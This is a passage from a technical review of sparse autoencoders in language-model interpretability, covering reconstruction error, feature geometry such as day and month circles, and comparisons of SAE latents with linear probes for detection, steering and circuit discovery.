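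In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing h with an SAE's reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same size. Claflin repeated this test and found that the SAE's error changed the output probabilities about three times as much as the random error did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites follow-up work in which the gap disappeared when researchers moved h towards another real activation vector instead of in a random direction. SAE errors thus seem to do about as much harm as ordinary differences between activations, while random errors seem to do unusually little. The gap may therefore not mean that SAEs systematically lose something important.

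### Does the error have a floor?

If SAEs miss features only because their dictionaries are too small, a large enough dictionary should reduce the error to almost nothing. Engels and colleagues tested this with Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give their fit for the unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317).

By this formula, the fraction of variance left unexplained is 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.22 for a million and 0.19 for a billion. The formula implies that no dictionary of this kind, however large, would explain more than about 81 per cent of the variance.

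However, the floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation. A curve with no floor, proportional to N^(−0.084), can also pass through 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at a million. At 131,072 latents, halfway between them on a log scale, this curve gives 0.26 and the formula with a floor gives 0.25. At a billion latents, the curve gives 0.12 and the formula with a floor gives 0.19. A formula with a constant term did fit best in OpenAI's earlier scaling study, but a small difference within the measured range can become a large one outside it.

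The fit also keeps the number of active latents fixed at about 60. An SAE with more active latents could have a lower floor, and a different method might have no floor.

One possible cause of a floor in the error is a dense component, a part of h that varies in many directions on nearly every token. Rebuilding a component that varies freely in 100 dimensions takes about 100 active latents, which is more than these SAEs use for the whole of h. OpenAI's researchers tested this idea by training SAEs on random noise. In their fits, doubling the dictionary reduced the width-dependent part of the error by only about 3 per cent for noise, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-2's activations. If h contains something like noise, larger dictionaries would hardly reduce the error on that part.

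### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues also looked for structure in the errors. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from h to the error on 150,000 of about 247,000 recorded activation vectors and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates. The share was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents.

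An error could be predictable in two simple ways. If the SAE made every vector 10 per cent too short, the error would be 0.1h. If it left out a whole subspace, the error would be the part of h in that subspace. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but shrinkage alone would produce an error in the same direction as h, with an overlap of 1. The predicted errors had an overlap of only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

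The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear readout of h explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a researcher can predict which tokens an SAE will reconstruct poorly without knowing what it will miss.

In the middle layers, as the dictionary grew, the part of the error that the linear map could predict shrank, while the rest stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the features a larger dictionary could learn are mostly in the predictable part, and that the unpredictable part may consist of something other than such features.

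To test this, they used the fact that the squared length of a sum of features is easy to predict. If h is the sum of perpendicular features that are each 0 or 1, with directions of length 1, then

|h|² = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n) · h,

which is a linear function of h. In real activations, a linear readout predicted |h|² almost perfectly, as one would expect if h consists largely of such features. It did notably worse on the squared length of the unpredictable part of the error.

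A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part also left more of the variance unexplained than one trained on the predictable part (59 per cent compared with 54 per cent), and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These fairly small differences are evidence that the two parts differ, but the unpredictable part could still contain some features.

The unpredictable part of the error affects the model's predictions, whatever it contains. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to its size. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the unpredictable part, so the limits of a one-pass encoder do not seem to be its main cause. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel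 alongside the sparse latents. This might improve the reconstruction, but a reader would then have to interpret a dense vector again.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

SAEs minimise the squared error |e|², which weights all directions equally, but the model's outputs can depend more on some directions than on others. Suppose an output equals 0.1h₁ + 10h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are coordinates of h with variances of 9 and 1. An SAE that reconstructs only h₁ explains 90 per cent of the activation variance, but only 0.09 of the output's variance of about 100. One that reconstructs only h₂ explains 10 per cent of the activation variance but preserves almost all of the output.

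Shi and colleagues describe a real example that Braun and co-workers found in 2024. At one place in a model, the direction with the highest variance had almost no effect on the output, except at the first position of a text. The researchers tested this by replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from another input. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained end to end, with the goal of preserving the model's output, had two.

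A reader of the ordinary SAE could therefore spend a lot of time labelling latents that hardly affect the model's output. But Braun and co-workers found that SAEs trained only end-to-end learned different latents from different random starting weights. Adding a training objective for the activations in later layers made the latents more stable.

A component with little variance can also have a large effect. In the Anthropic report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers calculated how a small change in h would affect a model's chance of producing each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over many texts to get one direction per token, called a J-lens vector after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation. J-space is the set of sparse, nonnegative combinations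 of these vectors.

Shi and colleagues obtained a vector for a concept by running the prompt "Tell me about" with the concept's name and subtracting the average vector for 100 other concepts. They report that the best combination of 16 J-lens vectors typically captured only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. But when the model had to name something from a category, this small component accounted for most of the effect of swapping two concepts' representations. The table shows how often the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs after the researchers swapped part of its representation with that of the first.

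| What the researchers swapped | Second concept in the top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component (6 to 7% of the variance) | 59% |
| Everything else in the concept vector | 5% |

The method itself produces some of this difference, because the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on output words, and the test measures output words. The rest of the concept vector may matter for other things. According to Anthropic, Claude could still hold normal conversations without J-space but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The number of J-lens vectors was somewhat arbitrary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

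An SAE that explained 93 per cent of a concept vector's variance could, in principle, miss the entire J-space component. Whether real SAEs do so is unknown. The report found that a small fraction of dictionary directions were aligned with J-space, while most of the others represented syntax and bookkeeping. It did not test how much of the J-space component survives when an SAE rebuilds an activation vector.

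### When many latents cover one curve

Some of what a model represents may not consist of separate directions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle, which needs only two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, day t is at (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is t/7 of a full turn. Moving forward three days from any day is then a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn.

An SAE can represent a circle exactly with four latents pointing up, down, left and right, using at most two of them for each point. But a sparsity penalty favours using only one latent per point. With 16 latents spaced evenly around the circle and only the nearest one active, the average squared error is about 1.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for eight latents. A large dictionary can therefore reconstruct the circle well with latents that each cover a short arc.

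Bhalla and colleagues examined whether SAEs do this with curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B, including those for days, years, colours and temperatures. They call these structures manifolds and distinguish three ways in which an SAE could represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold.
- **Shattering:** separate latents each cover their own part of it.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover it with overlaps, and no small group is enough.

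They trained SAEs of five designs, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed the manifold. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, as one would expect from dilution.

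Bhalla and colleagues used artificial data to test how this depends on sparsity. They mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes broke into pieces, and with more, the code became diluted. A real layer contains many structures of different dimensions, so no single sparsity level is likely to suit them all.

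To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. A reader can identify 1989 from the active latents for "ends in 9" and "1980s". But in a code made only of such latents, 1989 and 1990 would share none, even though they are adjacent. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for a model that counts characters. The model represents the count along a curve, which the latents divide into separate ranges.

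Bhalla and colleagues think that manifolds may explain several known problems with SAEs, including latents that differ between training runs. Steering with one latent could push h off the curve, and a label based on a short arc could miss what the whole curve represents. These explanations are plausible, but the problems can also have other causes, because absorption and hedging occur in toy models with no curves.

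To recover a manifold from an SAE, a researcher has to find the latents that belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways to do this using the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Statistics on which latents were active together separated the groups, but the overlap between dictionary directions did not. Using such statistics, they also found a structure they had not looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still consider grouping latents afterwards an unreliable workaround, because some latents respond to parts of several structures.

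### Can a circle come from separate features?

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how twelve on-off features, one for each month, can produce a circle in the activations. A circle there therefore does not prove that the model has a circular feature.

Suppose that texts about January often mention February and December but rarely July, and that how often two months occur together depends only on their distance in the calendar. If a network has to compress the twelve month features into two dimensions, the best linear compression is PCA. When correlations fall off smoothly with distance, PCA places month t at t/12 of a full turn around a circle. Neighbouring months overlap, and this interference helps the network reconstruct them because a text that mentions one is likely to mention the other. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues,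 by contrast, interference between unrelated features was mostly noise.

They trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features with correlations of this kind. Autoencoders with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve they gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

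The next experiment used real text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the autoencoder compressed this list into 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the months again formed a circle, although the inputs recorded only individual words. The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for "December", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other.

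If a language model forms its circle of months in this way, an SAE with one latent per month has the right features, and the circle reflects only how those features overlap. If the model instead computes with a position on the circle, the twelve latents split a single two-dimensional feature into pieces.

Experiments on language models do not settle whether the models use a circle of days or a separate feature for each day. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. But gradually replacing one separate feature with another could have the same effect. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Joshua Engels and co-workers changed only the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On questions about dates, this reproduced most of the effect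 of changing the whole layer, which shows that the circular part contains information these models use, but not that they use it by rotating around the circle.

GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to calculate with it, which fits the explanation that the circles come from word statistics.

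### What a list of labels loses

The overlaps between features can themselves contain information, whichever explanation of the circle is right. Leaving out the constant b and the reconstruction errors, the inner product of two activation vectors is

h · h′ = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j (d_i · d_j).

The inner product of two texts' sparse vectors, z · z′ = Σ_i z_i z′_i, counts only the latents that both texts activate. Suppose seven latents represent the days of the week, with directions evenly spaced around a circle. In the raw space, Monday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Thursday. In the sparse space, both similarities are 0, so Tuesday is no more similar to Monday than Thursday is.

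The dictionary's directions still contain this order, but a list of their labels omits it, as in Apollo Research's thought experiment. Its author, Jake Mendel, argues that such structure is common and that researchers noticed the circles first because two-dimensional shapes are easy to see.

He points to maps that place latents with similar directions close together. These maps contain rich patterns, such as clusters of related latents, whereas they should look random if the labels and a random arrangement of directions were a complete explanation. Feature splitting also suggests that directions are related to meaning, since the latents that divide up a property tend to have similar directions.

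Prieto and colleagues' results offer a simpler explanation for some of these patterns. Their autoencoders also grouped related words, such as sports terms, because compressing words that occur together is efficient. A cluster may therefore reflect which words occur together in the training text and have no further role in the model's computation. Mendel thinks the geometry is very likely important for computation, but maps of directions alone cannot show this.

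He also questions whether the latents are the basic structure. In a space where the distance between two sentences reflects how different their meanings are, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. A method that looks for clusters would find "boats" and "blue", even if some other principle organised the space. SAEs might succeed for a similar reason, and their latents would then be a by-product of a structure that nobody has described yet.

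### Information in combinations

Claflin proposes that networks also store how features combine. For example, "surprise" has a different meaning with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", and a sum of separate contributions may not capture the difference. To test this, Claflin predicted the reconstruction error from the latents, using a linear part and a part built from products of pairs:

e ≈ Σ_i z_i u_i + Σ_{i<j} z_i z_j q_ij,

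where u_i and q_ij are learned vectors. The full model computes the products in a compressed form, because 50,000 latents have more than a billion pairs.

Training this model together with the SAE reduced the reconstruction error by 41 per cent, from 0.275 to 0.162, and the change in the network's output probabilities by about 52 per cent. The linear part alone reduced that change by 51 per cent, and the nonlinear part alone by only 9 per cent. A correction that is linear in the latents needs no new kind of information, because adding each u_i to the dictionary direction d_i would have the same effect. Most of the improvement could therefore come from correcting an original dictionary that was not very good. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn some of these combinations as ordinary latents.

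The better evidence for the proposal comes from an experiment on formal and emotional language. Claflin trained a second SAE on the part of the model that handles combinations and, from its 7,500 latents, picked one that responded strongly to differences between the test texts. Changing this latent affected formal and casual words differently depending on whether they were emotional, so its effect was not just the sum of separate effects on formality and emotion. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but this is weak evidence for a latent chosen from so many. The study also covers only one layer of one 3-billion-parameter model.

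## Which vector serves better for detecting or changing a known concept?

Suppose an interpreter wants to detect texts about tennis, or make a model write about tennis, and can collect a few hundred labelled examples. She can use them to fit a direction in the raw activation vector, or look for latents in the sparse vector that match the concept. In both cases she can ignore the rest of the vector.

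### One direction is enough

A probe has to recover only one feature, so it can work even in a layer that holds more features than dimensions, where no linear reading can recover them all. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, interference was about a tenth of the signal, which is usually small enough to tell whether a feature is present. Training the probe can reduce the interference further by finding a better reading direction.

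The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. If the linear assumption holds, the result is

v = Δ_i w_i + Σ_{j≠i} Δ_j w_j,

where Δ_j is how much higher the average value of feature j is in the texts with the concept. If the other features are equally common in both sets, the sum is zero and v points exactly along the tennis direction, however much the feature directions overlap. If the tennis texts mention England more often, v also contains some of the England direction.

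A single latent contains no information that the raw activation vector lacks, and in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a linear probe could learn the latent's encoder weights. With enough examples, the best probe should therefore be at least as good as the best latent. But choosing one of 131,072 latents takes only 17 bits of information, while a probe on this layer has 4,096 weights to fit, so latents might work better when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

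### Detection on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token of each text. For the sparse version, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they trained logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw vector.

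They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

With 113 tasks and many SAEs, some latent probes will score best by chance. To guard against this, the researchers tried every method on each task, kept the one with the best validation score, and then measured its score on new test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when they excluded latent probes from the choice.

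The harder conditions, where latents had the best chance, gave similar results:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from latent probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No gain from latent probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain from latent probes |
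| Shifted data | Translated texts, altered names or harder examples, on eight tasks | Logistic regression on h did better |

One of the shifted tasks shows why a latent can fail. In English, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate that it depends on the language.

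An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that latent probes were slightly better than raw ones. That team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which latent probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the raw baseline still used only the last token. When they added a raw probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. A follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

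These results are weak evidence about whether latents match the model's features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Labels and examples

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts per layer came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept and test texts that included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

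The latent with the matching label had an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for a linear probe. Choosing the latent that did best on the training examples, regardless of its label, raised the average to 0.917, so most of the gap came from choosing latents by their labels. The test may also have been too easy to show differences between the better methods, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

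### Reading a chessboard

Board games allow a stricter test because the board position determines exactly which properties are true. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses language models trained on game records and defines two measures of how well an SAE recovers properties such as "there is a white knight on f3".

**Coverage** asks whether each property has its own latent. For each property, it takes the latent that detects it best and calculates

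F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, the precision, is the same as the latent's specificity, and R, the recall, is the same as its sensitivity. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties, so it is 1 only if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

**Board reconstruction** measures how well the latents together predict the board. For each latent, it first lists the properties that are almost always true when the latent is active. For a new position, it combines the lists of all active latents into a predicted board and calculates the F₁ of that prediction.

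For the chess model, Shi and colleagues report best SAE scores of 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction. Linear probes on the raw vector scored 0.98 on both.

Splitting could explain why the SAEs did so much better on reconstruction. Suppose ten latents respond to a white knight on f3, each in a different tenth of the positions with that knight and in no others. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F₁ for this property is only 0.18. But one of the ten is active whenever the knight is there, so the reconstruction always includes the knight. Detecting the knight from the latents would require finding all ten, while a single probe would be enough.

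The probes had labels for every property and the SAEs had none. This difference would make a test of discovery unfair, but it is realistic for someone who already knows the concept.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a project on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Their main test was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including new jailbreaks unlike the prompts in the training data. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The team had expected a probe on a few latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns from the training prompts.

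The latent probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

### Steering with a latent

To steer a model with latent j, a researcher typically sets the latent to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activation vector, and adds back the reconstruction error e so that nothing else changes:

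h′ = ĥ + (α − z_j) d_j + e = h + (α − z_j) d_j.

Steering with a latent adds a multiple of one direction to the raw vector, because the rest of the sparse vector cancels out. Steering with difference-in-means does the same, but its direction comes from a different source.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found a latent that was active on many kinds of errors in code. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there.

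As with the Arabic script latent, the effects matched what the researchers had inferred from the inputs alone, which is good evidence for their interpretations. But the researchers had chosen latents with clear interpretations, so the examples do not show how well steering works with a typical latent or whether another method would work better.

### Steering on AxBench

Wu and colleagues made that comparison by asking each steered model to follow ordinary instructions while also working a concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall. The table shows scores averaged over the four layers.

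| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for detection and steering together. Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, beat every other method.

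The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. The "cat" and "happy" example suggests why, since adding the best reading direction for "cat" to the activation also lowers "happy". Difference-in-means does not try to cancel interference, so its direction should be closer to the one the model uses to write the concept. Someone working with the raw vector may therefore need different directions to detect a concept and to change it.

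Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the published labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing latents by examples instead greatly improved detection but not steering, so better labels alone might not have helped steering much.

### Choosing latents for their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many latents steer badly because they mainly detect something in the input. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Raising it slightly had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer promotes the word "hair", and raising it by a suitable amount led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

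They calculate an output score to find latents of the second kind. They multiply the latent's direction by the model's output weights to get the 20 tokens it should promote most. Then they steer the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens. This requires one model run per latent and no labelled data.

When Arad and colleagues kept only SAE latents with a score of at least 0.1, they got AxBench steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs on these layers, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. Only part of the improvement came from the selection, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Those scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' SAE scores, perhaps because the two tests used different instructions or because the judge's ratings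 are unstable.

The selection also drops every concept whose latent scores too low, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts. The result shows that the output score can identify latents that steer well, but this does not help someone whose concept has no such latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used labelled data to match latents to concepts. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and looked for latents whose activity best predicted the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs that also passed a test based on the output score. On several forums, steering with these latents matched AxBench's result for LoRA but did worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score or using less sparse SAEs made only a modest difference.

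However, they took the LoRA figure from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the forum tags, so the tags may be easier. Researchers who have labelled examples also don't need an SAE to find a steering direction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent means than for controlling a product.

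*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose latents for steering. Latents whose directions are close to that of a probe tend to steer about equally well, so it may help to include several that share one concept. In this approach, a probe on the raw vector helps choose which latents to use.

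*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets out a way to test whether a latent that predicts an output also affects it. If F is the output of interest, the effect of latent j is

T = [F(h + εd_j) − F(h − εd_j)] / 2ε,

where ε is a quarter of the standard deviation of the reading along d_j. The step is tiny compared with setting a latent to ten times its maximum, so the activation stays close to its normal range. If a probe relies heavily on a latent but T is near zero, the latent is a good predictor with little direct effect.

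### Editing one property

Changing one property of an activation without changing the others is a more demanding test than steering towards a topic. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* runs this test on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

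The study first builds a supervised dictionary, using labels for the properties that matter, such as which name is the right answer. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, one can then replace one direction with another:

h′ = h − u_Mary + u_Anna.

The supervised dictionary gave excellent control over the model. This shows that the raw vector contains directions that allow precise edits if someone knows which properties to label.

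SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came closer to it than those trained on general web text. Tuning may account for part of this difference. An SAE for one narrow task takes little compute to train, so researchers can try many settings and keep the best one for that task. This is rarely possible with a general SAE.

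One problem, called occlusion in the study, was that a property the model used was missing from the latents because another property had a slightly larger effect on the activation vector. A supervised dictionary avoids this because its labels specify which properties to represent.

This pattern has exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which, when labelled data was scarce, ablating latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In another study they mention, latents were worse than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

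### Does a latent show what a detector relies on?

Even if latents are no more accurate, they might make a detector easier to check. If a tennis probe trained on raw activations also partly detects England, a person can't see this from its thousands of weights. With a probe on 16 latents, a person can look at the texts that activate each one.

In a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a detector could do well without using any difference in the writing itself. They later found that they could have discovered this without an SAE. When they ran the probe trained on raw activations on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, its highest values were also on punctuation.

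A raw probe gives only one value per token, so if it relies on several unrelated cues, the strongest may hide the rest. A latent probe lists the cues separately.

A latent also helped reveal errors in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The latent was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25 per cent of them. The probe on raw activations had flagged similar sentences.

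On the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed, the latent was considerably more accurate than the raw probe. But if the vote is right, the labels are all wrong on these sentences, so any probe that had learned the labels closely would do badly there. Over all the test sentences, the latent and the raw probe were about equally accurate.

The researchers also tried to use the descriptions to improve a detector. For three of the shifted tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. The descriptions can also be misleading. One latent detected references to Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone choosing latents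 by description would probably have rejected it.

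## What does the sparse vector add in finding unknown concepts and tracing computations?

A researcher needs labelled texts to train a probe for a known concept such as tennis. She can't label texts when she wants to learn which properties of a headline attract readers, or what a model represents while it writes a poem, because she doesn't yet know which properties to label.

### Finding concepts without labels

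A researcher using probes can find only the properties she thinks to test. In the Othello model, probes worked well only once the researchers thought of trying "my stone" and "your stone". A dictionary doesn't require such guesses, because researchers label its latents after training. In the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million latents were still live after training, and each is a candidate to inspect. A researcher could also inspect the coordinates of the residual stream, but few of them have a meaning anyone could describe.

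Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains why results on SAEs look mixed. SAEs lost to simple baselines when researchers chose the concept beforehand, as in the detection and steering tests, but did well when the task was to find the concept. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to her question, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise.

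One of their two main examples is a 2025 study by Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper, and colleagues. They trained an SAE on text embeddings of a large set of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how much readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe those latents. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than picking embedding coordinates directly, prompting a language model, or using topic models. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

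Once researchers have named a concept, they can check it without the SAE by labelling the headlines for that concept and testing whether the labels predict engagement. Peng and colleagues therefore consider unreliable latents less harmful in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to test whether protests predict engagement.

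The check has to use headlines that weren't used to choose the latents. If someone tests 131,072 latents at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 6,550 will pass by chance even if none of them is related to engagement.

Checking cannot recover a concept that the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latents, and they describe even their largest set of latents as incomplete. Failing to find a latent for deception, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

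In the other main example, Jack Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic gave a model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line or only on reaching the end. They found that a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active immediately after the first line, which suggests that the model planned ahead. They then confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues point out that the precision of the "rabbit" latent mattered. If it had responded to animals in general, its activity would have revealed little about the rhyme.

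A similar search can reveal what a classifier has learned by mistake. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, like the one in SAEBench's test for spurious correlations. A person looked at the latents that most affected the classifier's output and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where the output should ideally predict gender no better than chance.

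| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing latents and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

With neurons instead of sparse features, accuracy on profession rose only to 75.5 per cent. The person editing the sparse features did not need balanced data, or even to know beforehand that gender was the problem.

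These examples support the distinction between known and unknown concepts, but methods for discovering concepts should be compared with strong baselines just as methods for detecting them should. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that a detector of AI-written text relied on punctuation, but later found that an ordinary probe would have revealed the same thing. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may turn out to be useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem.

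### How many latents does a behaviour need?

A list of active latents shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computes its output from that. To explain a computation, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task.

Marks and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They trained SAEs on the outputs of every attention and MLP layer and on the residual stream after every layer. They used gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the model's preference for the right verb, and kept the latents with the largest effects. They treated each reconstruction error as a single component, called an error node, so that the latents and errors together added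 up to the original activations.

To test a circuit C, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the preference for the right verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference.

Circuits of latents with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits built from the coordinates of the same activations needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Ablating a few latents destroyed the model's performance on the task, but it took hundreds of coordinates to do the same.

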